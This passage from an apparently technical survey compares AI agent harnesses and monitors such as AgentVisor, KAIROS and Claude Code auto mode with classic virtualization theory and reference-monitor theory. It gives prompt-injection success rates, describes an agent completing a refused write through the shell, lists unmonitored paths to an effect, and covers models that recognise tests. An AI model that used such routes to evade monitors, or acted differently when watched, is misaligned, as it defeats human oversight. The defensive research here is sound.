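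1. Trap. The agent proposes a tool call (f, args), where f is the name of the tool and args are its arguments. Here f sends an email and args include the outside address. AgentVisor intercepts the call before it runs.
2. Input to the visor. The visor receives the system instruction (the standing orders from whoever set up the assistant), the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned history. The history holds earlier tool names, arguments and short summaries or status reports of results. It leaves out the raw message, so the visor never reads the planted text directly.
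3. Suitability. The visor asks whether this assistant may use this tool at all. An email assistant may send email, so the call passes.
4. Taint. The visor asks whether the goal behind the call follows from the user's request or from a legitimate step towards it. The user wanted a summary and forwarding is a new goal, so the call fails.
5. Integrity. For calls that get this far, the visor compares the arguments with what the user specified. This check is for cases where the user did ask to send a message and planted text changed the recipient.
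6. Exception. The visor returns a record with five fields: the check that failed, the rule that the call broke, the reason, the constraints on the next attempt (such as "only summarize") and the objective that is still allowed.
7. Retry. The agent proposes one new call with the exception in view, and AgentVisor executes it.

AgentVisor uses "taint" in an unusual sense. Its visor checks whether a goal fits a request and does not track data. In most security work, taint tracking labels data from an untrusted source and follows it through the program.

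AgentVisor differs most from a hypervisor in how it handles retries. A hypervisor handles every trap the same way, but AgentVisor does not check the second call, so an agent that has just failed a check gets one unsupervised action. Ying and colleagues chose a single round because more rounds gained little. Moving from one round to two left attack success on indirect injections at 1.73%, raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 1.29 percentage points and took 1.45 times as long. A single round is reasonable when planted text has confused the agent, since the explanation usually corrects it. With a determined agent, however, complete trapping fails just when the visor has evidence of trouble.

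### How AgentVisor did in tests

Ying and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the system instruction. The researchers paired each of seven language tasks with every task in the set as the attacker's goal and drew 100 examples per pair, for 4,900 cases. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent reads. For this they used the 629 cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and workplace tools.

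Overall, they report that attack success fell to 0.65% and the agent's utility fell by an average of 1.45%. With GPT-4o as the agent, the utility figure is the average of a 2.9-point drop on the direct benchmark and no change on AgentDojo. Direct attacks succeeded 83% to 97% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded with the defence in place.

AgentVisor's good result on indirect attacks rests mostly on one of the seven attack templates. That template worked 45% of the time on the undefended agent, and AgentVisor cut this to 0.69%. The other six each worked less than 4% of the time without a defence, so there was little for AgentVisor to prevent.

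Removing the checks one at a time suggests that each serves a different purpose. Without the suitability check, direct attacks succeeded 39% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 13% of the time without the taint check and about 9% without the integrity check.

All seven templates were fixed, handwritten texts. Ying and colleagues left out attacks that search automatically for effective wording because, they argued, these are expensive and transfer poorly. They ran one small test with injections aimed at the visor itself, and none succeeded. Hempel and colleagues went further with KAIROS, using a model that rewrote each injection over six rounds. These attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for fixed injections on AgentDojo. The two figures come from different agent models, which may explain part of the gap. Hempel and colleagues regard 8.8% as a lower bound on the success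 rate of adaptive attackers.

The visor is also limited because it is itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests. In Lin and colleagues' terms, it does the control plane's job but runs in the probabilistic plane. Keeping raw documents away from it removes an attacker's easiest route, but in direct injection the user's request is the attack, and the visor has to read it. A hypervisor identifies an instruction from its binary code, so nothing the guest writes can make it mistake a load for an addition. The visor classifies by interpreting text, and the evidence that it does so accurately consists of tests like these.

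### Equivalence without a bare machine

Equivalence compares a guest's behavior in a virtual machine with its behavior on the real machine, but it is hard to say what the real machine would be for a model. Without a harness, a model can only write text, because the harness supplies its tools, instructions and memory of earlier steps.

Changing the harness can therefore change what the model achieves, even when nothing blocks a call. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran the same 80 programming tasks on Claude Opus 4.8 under Anthropic's harness and a vendor-neutral one. Each run had its own microVM, and the harnesses' own sandboxes were off. The solve rates were 48.8% and 50.0%, respectively, with no clear difference overall. But Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points better on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing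 the data, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If it holds, two harnesses are more like two different computers than like a computer and its duplicate.

The fairest baseline for judging equivalence is probably the same harness with its checks switched off. If a check approves a call and its only effect is a delay, the guest carries on as it would have without the check, so equivalence holds. Equivalence fails when a check refuses a call.

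A hypervisor rarely refuses in this sense. It gives the guest the result the real machine would have given, even when that result is an error, like the memory trap at address 180 in the earlier example. A harness that blocks a call leaves the outside world unchanged and adds a message to the model's context. The model then chooses its next step from a different context than it would have had if the call had run.

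Commercial harnesses do this on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier, another language model, reviews risky actions in place of a person. When a call is blocked, the harness returns a tool result to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also returns an explanation, and reports that the agent can often narrow the action or choose another tool. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

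A refusal does not always lead an agent to a safer action. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, when the file tool refused a write, the model usually completed the same write through the shell.

Some refusals fit the 1974 definition, which allows a comparison with a smaller real machine. Similarly, a sandbox that makes a directory read-only behaves like an ordinary computer on which that directory is read-only, and programs already have to handle such computers. A classifier's refusals are harder to fit because they can depend on the conversation, which is not how an ordinary computer works. The classifier may allow a command in one conversation and block the identical command in another because the user phrased the request differently.

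### Holding an action instead of refusing it

KAIROS comes closer to what a hypervisor does. Its monitor can release an operation, refuse it or hold it while the agent continues. It applies a held file write to a copy that only the agent sees. It can also hold a network request and return a stand-in reply, unless the agent needs the real one, as when it fetches a web page. In that case, the monitor has to decide before sending the request.

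The monitor can hold an operation that may be either an ordinary setup step or the start of an attack, since later events may be needed to tell which. Before anything becomes irreversible, a separate language model examines the record and releases or refuses the held operations. Without this option, the monitor would have to refuse every operation it could not confirm as safe under its policy. When Hempel and colleagues tried that, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. The experiment tests the decision procedure more than the microVM boundary, because AgentDojo's tools are simulated and an adapter had to turn each tool call into an event for the monitor.

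If the monitor releases a held operation, the agent has lost nothing and equivalence holds. If it refuses, equivalence holds only for outside observers, to whom the operation never happened. The agent's context still contains a reply to a request that was never sent, and KAIROS cannot erase that reply because it has no access to an unmodified agent's context. The monitor therefore has to notify the agent. The 1974 model avoids this problem because the hypervisor controls all of the guest's state.

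Holding also gets harder as tasks get longer. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usefulness when they had to continue past one held operation and 62% when they had to continue past two or more.

### Whether equivalence is worth having

The traditional case for equivalence applies to the machine underneath an agent. *Bao-Enclave* (2022) explains equivalence as enough compatibility for guest software to run unmodified. Airlock relies on this compatibility and keeps the standard interfaces for virtual devices, so that Claude Code or Codex can run inside it without changes, even though another virtual machine inspects all their traffic.

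The case is much weaker for a harness's decisions. Suppose a harness blocked an email and returned "sent". The agent would tell its user that the email had gone out, and might plan its next steps around the recipient's reply. To keep up the pretence, the harness would have to invent that reply. A hypervisor can sustain its illusion because it only has to imitate a processor and some devices, but a harness would eventually have to imitate other people.

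Refusals also work better when they come with an explanation. When Ying and colleagues removed the exception and retry from AgentVisor and only blocked bad calls, the agent completed none of its original tasks under direct attack and 13% under indirect attack. With the explanation and retry, it completed 86% and 67%. Anthropic makes a similar point about false alarms, which then lead to one retry instead of ending the session.

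Virtualization designers face a similar choice. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes full virtualization as transparent, requiring no changes to the guest's operating system or applications. In the main alternative, paravirtualization, developers modify the guest's kernel to call the hypervisor explicitly. A harness that explains its refusals is closer to paravirtualization. Paravirtualization is convenient because the guest cooperates, but the hypervisor must still withstand a guest that does not. Similarly, an instruction to respect the block won't restrain a determined agent, and the explanation may help it. Of the measures in Claude Code's response to a refusal, only the limit on the number of attempts works regardless of what the model does.

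### Guests that recognize where they are

Equivalence also matters when someone uses a sandbox to learn how an agent behaves outside it. Conventional programs can often detect a virtual machine, for example through the Pentium instructions that Robin and Irvine listed, and Guri's result rules out hiding a hypervisor from every such program. Some malware checks for a virtual machine and stays inactive if it finds one, so that analysts don't see what it does.

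Models can do something similar by reading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews evidence that frontier models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes that recognizing a test could distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it knows actions in a simulation have no consequences.

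Evidence is mixed on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and other work in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous tasks in chat and in control of simulated robots, one model's actions were unsafe in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Yet in one episode a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, and then carried out the hazardous pour anyway. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because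 the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

A program detects a virtual machine from the state and timing of the hardware, which equivalence is at least meant to preserve, but a model can recognize a test from the content of the task. A better hypervisor would not prevent this, because even an exact duplicate of a computer would not make a contrived task look real. In *SayDo*, models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. They seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes but only 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. Whether a boundary holds against a given action does not depend on what the model believes, but a model making few attempts to cross a boundary in a sandbox is weak evidence about how hard it would try elsewhere.

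### Efficiency

The model's own text generation, which no harness interrupts, is the closest thing an agent has to an innocuous instruction. Whether other operations run without interruption depends on the harness's design. AgentVisor's visor examines every tool call, and tasks take about 1.4 times as long when there is no attack and 1.7 to 2.3 times as long during one.

Other designs reserve the model for doubtful cases. Claude Code's auto mode skips the classifier for file reads, searches, edits inside the project directory and anything that a narrow user rule allows. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which first gives a one-word verdict and reasons at length only if that verdict is to block. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, KAIROS's written policy released 83% of operations without calling a model, and the model calls for the rest increased token use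 by 17.7%. KAIROS's microVM boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply.

These exemptions are looser than Popek and Goldberg's, which cover only innocuous instructions, those that are harmless in every state of the machine. An edit inside the project directory is usually harmless, but the agent may be writing code that will run later. Anthropic accepts this risk because people can review such edits through version control.

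A model-based check can also make errors, which a trap does not. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the two-stage classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who themselves caught 13.6%. Outside testers at Apollo Research also attacked the classifier, and its miss rate on their attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. For an agent that makes occasional mistakes, this is a large improvement on a tired person clicking "approve". But a low miss rate is a different kind of property from the theorem's condition, which allows no sensitive instruction to run unsupervised. Anthropic itself writes that "any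 probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

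## Resource control: limiting, revoking and reclaiming

The 1974 definition of resource control requires that a guest reach only the resources the hypervisor allotted to it, and that the hypervisor be able to regain them. The formal version used in the proof includes only the first requirement. The second is easy to overlook when memory is the only resource, because memory never leaves the machine, and the hypervisor can reclaim it by copying the guest's data to disk and giving the space to another guest.

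An agent also uses resources that its supervisor does not own. Once the agent has sent an email or paid an invoice, no program on the computer can reverse that. A supervisor may therefore satisfy one half of the definition and fail the other, depending on the resource.

### What an agent consumes

| Resource | What can limit it | What can take it back | What nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
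| Processor time | The kernel or hypervisor | The same layer, by pausing the guest | Time already used |
| Memory | The kernel or hypervisor | The same layer, by moving the contents to disk or ending processes | Unsaved work, if processes end |
| Processes | The kernel | The kernel, by ending them | Unsaved work |
| Files | The kernel, or a monitor that supplies the guest's files | The same layer, by withdrawing access or restoring an earlier copy | Copies already sent elsewhere |
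| Network access | The kernel, the hypervisor or a proxy outside the guest | The same layer, by closing connections | Data already sent |
| Tokens | The harness, a proxy or the model's provider | The same layer, but only the unspent part of a budget | Tokens already used |
| Money | The harness or a proxy for model calls, the payment service for purchases | The same layer for unspent money, the payee for the rest | Payments that the payee will not refund |
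| Credentials | The issuer, or a program that holds them for the agent | The issuer, by revoking them | Anything the agent did with them earlier |

The kernel has no record of the last three. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) therefore separates the resources an agent uses for reasoning from those it uses for execution. A supervisor that watches only the agent's process may see it idle while the agent runs up a large bill for model calls.

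Limiting the length of the context does not reliably limit that bill either. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole context each time, and the provider charges a lower rate for the part it has cached. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, give the cost of one call as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O,

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number written to it, U the number of uncached input tokens and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the matching price per token. For one model they used, a million cached tokens cost $0.11 and a million output tokens cost $11. Rereading a context of 100,000 tokens then costs 1.1 cents, as much as generating 1,000 new ones, and the agent pays this again at every step, even for a one-line file search. Among runs with similar context sizes, those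 with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. A supervisor that wants to cap spending has to price every call and keep a running total.

### Control groups and virtual machine memory

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) documents the control groups that Linux uses to limit processor time, memory and the number of processes. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts begins in the same group. The groups form a tree. A user can create further groups inside a group and divide its resources among them, but "nothing can escape the resource restrictions imposed by the parent".

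Suppose an administrator puts a coding agent in a group and sets its processor limit to 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000. All the agent's processes together get at most half of one processor's time, however many the agent starts. The limit also covers a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended.

A group has two memory limits. Above the soft limit, the kernel slows the group down and tries to free some of its memory. If the group still exceeds the hard limit, the kernel kills processes.

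The administrator can take resources back by freezing or killing the group. Freezing stops every process in the group until someone unfreezes it, which recovers processor time but leaves the memory occupied. Killing the group recovers both, and the kernel handles any processes forked during the kill. Neither operation requires the agent's cooperation, so control groups satisfy both halves of the definition for these resources.

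They do so only when someone configures them, because the controllers start switched off and the default is no limit. Heo also describes the memory accounting as "not completely water-tight", although it tracks all the major uses. A control group is part of the host's kernel, so its limits are only as reliable as that kernel.

A hypervisor can set a memory limit that covers the guest's kernel too. In the earlier example, the guest had 200 locations, and no instruction could give it more. Taking some of them back is harder. If the hypervisor reduced the bound to 150, a guest that kept data at address 180 would get a memory trap that it would not get on a real machine. With paged memory, the hypervisor can instead copy a page to disk and mark it inaccessible. When the guest next uses that page, the processor traps, and the hypervisor restores the contents and lets the guest continue. This only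 slows the guest down, which equivalence permits.

### Taking memory back from a working agent

Agents use memory in short bursts, which makes it hard to choose a fixed limit. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the memory use of Claude Code on 144 programming tasks. The harness held steady at about 185 MB, but tool calls such as test runs pushed the total up for a second or two at a time. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. A limit set at the peak wastes over 90% of the allotted memory, while the kernel may kill the agent during a test run if the limit is near the average. Killing an agent does more harm than killing a typical web service, because the harness's process holds the conversation so far and a restarted agent may not find the same solution.

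AgentCgroup gives each shell command its own control group inside the agent's group, so that a limit can restrict a test run without restricting the harness. When memory runs short, it slows or freezes low-priority work rather than killing it. In one test, three replayed agents needed about 1,233 MB in total on a machine with 1,100 MB available. The kernel killed one of them when AgentCgroup was not used, but all three finished when it was. An agent can also declare how much memory it expects a command to need. These declarations are advisory, and an agent could declare any amount, so enforcement depends on the parent group's limit.

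Another approach is to reclaim memory while the agent is waiting for its model. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a proxy between the harness and the model. When the host's memory is more than 90% full, TideSand selects sandboxes whose agents are waiting and has the kernel move 80% of their memory to disk. When the model's next tool call arrives, the proxy holds it until the memory is restored. It also holds demanding calls until enough processor capacity is free. The agent cannot distinguish the delay from a slow model.

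If the host becomes overloaded, TideSand stops some tool calls, restores their sandboxes from checkpoints and reruns the calls later. This happened to fewer than 0.5% of calls. TideSand checkpoints a harness's context by saving the whole container, including the harness, although Zheng and colleagues had written that such context could not be checkpointed. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a host that reserved each sandbox's full allotment.

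TideSand does this because some agents make decisions based on timing. An agent trying to speed up a program will time each version and keep the faster one. Li and colleagues rescored the final programs from a set of such tasks under different conditions. On a host that admitted sandboxes whenever it seemed to have room, scores differed by 77% on average from those on a host with reserved resources, with a standard deviation of 278%. Under TideSand the average difference was 4%. The exception for timing in the 1974 definition is therefore more serious for these agents than for most programs, because a shortage of processor time can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion even when every tool call returns correct output.

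### Wrapping an unmodified harness

AgentCgroup and TideSand both work without changes to the harness, which is useful because agent command-line tools tend to lack their own resource accounting. Park and colleagues go further with Agency, a platform that wraps Claude Code or Codex and captures everything the harness does.

Agency starts the harness inside a container under ptrace, a Linux facility that lets one process observe and control another, and places it in a control group. Agency captures model calls, file accesses and process launches, and forwards them to a second component on the host, which logs each action and can change it before it proceeds.

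This arrangement lets Agency queue resource-intensive tool calls. Suppose two agents on one machine each try to run a benchmark that needs most of the processor cores. Agency reads each agent's resource use from the control groups and lets the first benchmark run. It freezes the second agent's whole process tree, including the harness, until enough cores are free. Freezing the harness keeps its internal timers from interfering.

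To check that the wrapper does not interfere with the agent, Park and colleagues ran five programming tasks 100 times each with Agency and 100 times without it. The average run cost 7.46 cents with Agency and 7.66 cents without, a difference within the range of chance. In their main experiments, they measured savings on model calls, which reached 35%, but not how well the queue works. Because they designed Agency to reduce costs, and its tracing component shares a container with the harness, it is better suited to metering an ordinary agent than to restraining one that tries to evade its limits.

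### Capabilities and budgets

A control group can limit an agent to half a processor, but it cannot express a rule such as "may push to this repository twice before Friday". *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that can. An agent needs a capability for each operation. A capability is a record that names a resource, what the holder may do with it, and the terms of use, which can include an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. An agent can pass a capability on to a child agent only in the same or a narrower form. It can also acquire new tools and skills, but these do not give it authority over anything that already exists.

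Revoking a permission takes more than deleting a record, because an agent that restarts from saved state would regain any revoked permissions that the state included. When Agent libOS starts a new agent from a checkpoint, it compares the saved capabilities with the current ones and drops any that have expired or been revoked.

Agent libOS uses budgets to limit tokens, tool calls, bytes and processor time. Before a model call, it reserves the most that the call could use, and afterwards it deducts what the call did use. For example, if an agent has 100,000 tokens left and a call could use 30,000, the agent has 70,000 available for other calls during that call. If the call uses 12,000, the other 18,000 return to the budget, leaving 88,000. If the system crashes and has no better measurement, it deducts the full 30,000. Every deduction also applies to the budgets of the agent's ancestors, so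 an agent can't gain tokens by creating children.

In a small test suite of 33 tasks, Zhang found no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals among 119 cases. Zhang notes that the system's token counters do not measure money, partly because one logical call may involve several attempts. Zhang also notes that the system is not a kernel-grade sandbox, so it still needs a lower layer to limit what a running program does.

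### Effects outside the machine

Restoring a checkpoint undoes what a tool call did inside the sandbox, but not what it sent out. If a stopped call had already placed an order with a shop, running it again could place a second one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their state between sessions, lists duplicated side effects as a typical failure and notes that payments and sent messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. Of the 435 works it classified, only 27 offered any form of rollback.

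To avoid duplicating external actions, Agent libOS records each intended action before contacting an outside service, then records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a payment went through, the runtime marks the payment as unknown and does not retry it automatically, which prevents a second payment but does not recover the first.

Stopping the agent doesn't recover everything either. Killing a control group ends the agent's processes, but a credential remains valid until the service that issued it revokes it, and a remote job may keep running. Sharma and Shah argue that a proper shutdown should cancel outstanding tool calls, revoke delegated credentials and close sessions. For calls that nobody can cancel, they recommend recording compensating actions or a plan for repair. Compensating actions such as a refund or a corrected email can reduce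 the harm, but they carry their own risks, and the recipient has still read the original email.

A more reliable approach is to delay the effect until a supervisor has judged it. *Atomix* (2026) does this at the tool interface by grouping tool calls into a transaction, as databases do, and holding irreversible effects until the transaction commits. Reversible effects can go out early, and Atomix compensates for them where possible if the transaction aborts. In a test with 500 invalid and 500 valid sends, it blocked all the invalid ones and released all the valid ones. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) applies the same principle to a whole task, checking the combined sequence of actions before releasing any external effect.

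Hempel and colleagues point out that transactions at the tool interface miss any effect a program produces outside that interface. KAIROS avoids this gap because its boundary surrounds the whole virtual machine.

### How KAIROS holds an effect

KAIROS offers three guarantees for everything that leaves the virtual machine:

1. Every effect passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
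3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the host and monitor are correct, there are no other channels out, and the model provider does not collude with the attacker. Hempel and colleagues exclude virtual machine escapes, covert channels and attacks on availability, so KAIROS still needs ordinary limits on memory and processor time.

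In one of their examples, an agent follows an online guide while setting up a code repository, and the guide tells it to install a script that runs before every commit. Many legitimate guides do the same, so nothing about the file itself shows whether it is harmful. KAIROS proceeds as follows:

1. The monitor cannot trace the script to a trusted source, so it holds the write, and only the agent sees the new file.
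2. The agent continues and makes a commit, which runs the script.
3. The script tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, and the written policy refuses the request.
4. On this evidence the reviewing model, which Hempel and colleagues call the oracle, discards the script.

If the oracle had approved the script, the monitor would have copied the held changes into the real directory. The oracle can decide only cases that the policy leaves open, and cannot overturn a refusal. The prototype holds only one set of changes at a time, so a second doubtful effect forces a decision on the first.

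Without a defence, 47.0% of the AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, compared with 2.7% with KAIROS. The undefended agent also completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks (82.7%) than the agent with KAIROS. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's program in advance, allowed 0.2% of attacks but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time with KAIROS and 37.8% without it. KAIROS lowered task completion on that benchmark, where the agent under attack completed 37.1% of its tasks instead of 55.5%.

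### What value matching misses

The guarantees determine when an effect can leave, but they don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. To decide which to release, KAIROS checks whether the values that steer an effect, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source. It cannot trace a value through the model, so it treats a value as trusted if its text matches a value from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. It uses a similar comparison to check for sensitive data in anything about to leave.

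Comparing text goes wrong in three situations:

- The agent transforms a value. If the value was trusted, the monitor no longer recognizes it and holds the effect, which costs time. If the data was sensitive, the monitor may release it.
- An attacker's value is identical to a trusted one. The monitor then treats it as trusted.
- The agent moves sensitive data to another location before reading it. The label belongs to the original location and does not follow the data.

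When judging which effects KAIROS should release, Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values. An agent misled by a planted instruction will often fit this assumption, but a determined agent may not. In that case, KAIROS still guarantees that nothing leaves without a decision, but not that the decision is right. Labelling everything the agent writes after it reads untrusted text would close this gap, although the monitor would then hold nearly every later effect.

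### Which half carries over

The first half of the 1974 property carries over to agents with little change. Kernels and hypervisors already keep a guest within its allotted memory, processor time and files, and the same principle extends to outside services if every channel passes through the supervisor. A memory allotment can be stated as an amount, but for a credential the supervisor has to specify which operations the agent may perform with it, how often and until when. It helps if the agent never holds the credential. In Agent libOS, the host supplies the credentials when it contacts an outside service, so withdrawing a capability ends the agent's access even if the credential stays valid.

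The second half carries over only for resources that stay inside the machine, and even then, reclaiming them at the wrong moment can distort an agent's measurements. For messages, payments and disclosed data, "can regain" has no literal meaning and needs a new definition. The second KAIROS guarantee, that no effect becomes irreversible before the supervisor releases it, provides most of that definition. The supervisor may still release the wrong effect, so the definition should also require a preset limit on how much the supervisor can release and the power to stop further effects without the agent's cooperation. For example, if an agent may spend at most $50 without a person's approval, a mistaken decision by the monitor can lose no more than that.

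## Mediation: whether every sensitive operation reaches a protected check

KAIROS's first guarantee, that every effect passes through the monitor, is based on the reference monitor, an idea older than the virtualization theorem. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and a panel of specialists found that no commercial system could allow this safely. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes programs to get at other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the reference monitor as the panel's remedy.

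### The reference monitor and complete mediation

A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson sets three conditions for the hardware and software that carry out the check:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must run on every access, without exception.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests that are certain to be complete.

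Anderson treats any program that runs with the check suspended as part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed this requirement. A bounds register confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the bounds check off. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the security apparatus, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely.

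Claude Code's sandbox does not cover local tool servers, the separate programs that supply a harness with extra tools. By Anderson's reasoning, each of these servers is therefore part of the agent's trusted computing base, no matter who wrote it. So is any command that the harness reruns outside the sandbox.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". Under this requirement, the check must work during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, because the user's authority may have changed since.

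### How this differs from the 1974 condition

Popek and Goldberg's condition applies to instructions rather than to the accesses that a reference monitor checks. In their model, the relocation-bounds register lets valid memory accesses through without a trap, so it works as a small reference monitor in hardware. The traps protect the register's settings. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar arrangement, in which the supervisor protects its own tables with the same hardware that separates users.

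The two tests give different answers in several cases:

| Case | Every sensitive instruction must be privileged | Reference monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The processor ignores a guest's attempt to turn off interrupts | Fails, because the guest then misbehaves | Passes, because the guest gains no access |
| A guest reads a register that describes the real machine | Fails | Fails only if the policy protects that information |
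| The hypervisor is too large to analyze | Passes | Fails |
| The hypervisor gives a guest the wrong memory bounds | Passes, because the condition is about the processor | Fails |
| The system restores a saved session without checking it | Not covered | Fails complete mediation |

A reference monitor is allowed to refuse an operation, so it suits a harness better than equivalence does. But it is harder to apply, because no manual lists everything an agent can do.

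### Fixed tools and general programming

Anderson accepted that one kind of system could be secure on the computers of the time, a database query program with its own check on every reference to the database. Users could have access only to the query facilities and could not be able to use them for general programming. Everyone who worked on the query program or the operating system beneath it also had to be trustworthy, since any of them could have left a hidden way in.

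An assistant with a calendar tool and an email tool is a lot like that query program. The model can request only those operations, and the harness can examine each one. A coding agent is different because its shell lets it write and run programs, which the exception ruled out. For users who could program, Anderson concluded that the defense had to be in whatever controls the execution of arbitrary programs. On a developer's laptop, that is the kernel or a hypervisor.

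Giving an agent one more tool can make a harness's check on tool calls badly incomplete, even if the check was complete before.

### Fifteen paths to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues came closest to writing the missing manual. In *guardscope*, they worked backwards from what real harnesses do and arrived at 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect. Two AI models proposed and reviewed candidate paths alongside them. They then worked out which paths would cross a check in each of eight designs:

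- no check at all
- a gateway, a program between the harness and its tool servers, that handles tool calls sent over HTTP
- the same gateway plus a block on all other outgoing network traffic
- that gateway and block, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway
- the harness's own permission checks
- those permission checks plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness process
- a check in the operating system's kernel

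The table gives their results for the widest gateway, the harness's own checks and the kernel. "Yes" means only that the action crosses a check, which may still wrongly allow or block it.

| Path | Widest gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that changes only the harness's own memory | No | Yes | No |
| A file or network operation that the harness process performs itself | No | No | Yes |
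| A program that a tool call starts | No | Yes | Yes |
| A direct network connection | Blocked | No | Yes |
| A request to a helper program on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
| A call to a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A call to a tool server over standard input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A call to a tool server over another local channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
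| Delegation to a subagent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| A job handed to a scheduler or similar service | No | No | Depends |
| A process that outlives its tool call | No | No | Yes |
| An effect that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| A request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| A request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

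Five paths have "No" in both of the first two columns, and no other gateway or harness design checks them either. A control at the kernel position covers 13 paths unconditionally. It misses tools that act only in the harness's memory, and it catches a scheduled job only if it monitors the relevant kernel events.

A kernel check, like checks at every lower layer, loses the meaning of an operation. It receives a file path or network address and the process's history, but no indication of which tool call was responsible. It also picks up events from programs unrelated to the agent.

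Some of the "No" entries for the harness are too harsh. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example of operations that the harness performs itself. The entry is fair for the file operation itself, which gets no further check, but a permission rule can still block the tool call that leads to it. The harness column also leaves out operating-system sandboxes, so it understates the protection Codex has in its default mode, where the kernel restricts whatever a shell command starts.

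### What the measurements found

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues built each of the eight designs and ran the same 15 actions through it. A script replayed the actions without a model, so every run was identical. A run counted only if the control had first refused one forbidden action and logged the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would look like one that an action had bypassed.

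They checked the control's own log against a separate sensor's record of events in the host's kernel. If the log listed an action as denied, they confirmed that the kernel record showed no trace of the action taking effect.

Together, the harness's permission checks and a gateway checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the only kernel-level control tested, checked seven of those eight actions, allowing six and killing one. It missed the eighth, a network message of a type it was known not to monitor, and all seven tool calls. So a check in the kernel may cover 13 paths in principle, but a real product covers only the events its developers have hooked.

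Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining checks in gateways and harnesses gives each decision more information but does not widen coverage. This is right for the five paths that all such checks miss, but too strong as a general statement. A gateway that blocks outgoing traffic stops direct connections that the harness misses, and the harness checks programs that the gateway misses. Their own results also support combining layers. The harness checks and ActPlane between them covered 14 of the 15 actions, and the network block stopped the remaining one in another run, although they never ran all three together.

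The 15 actions exercise only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over standard input and output, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The results for the other eleven come from analysis alone. No one can be sure that the list of 15 is complete, and a new kind of tool could add a path that a previously complete check would miss.

### An inventory of missing mechanisms

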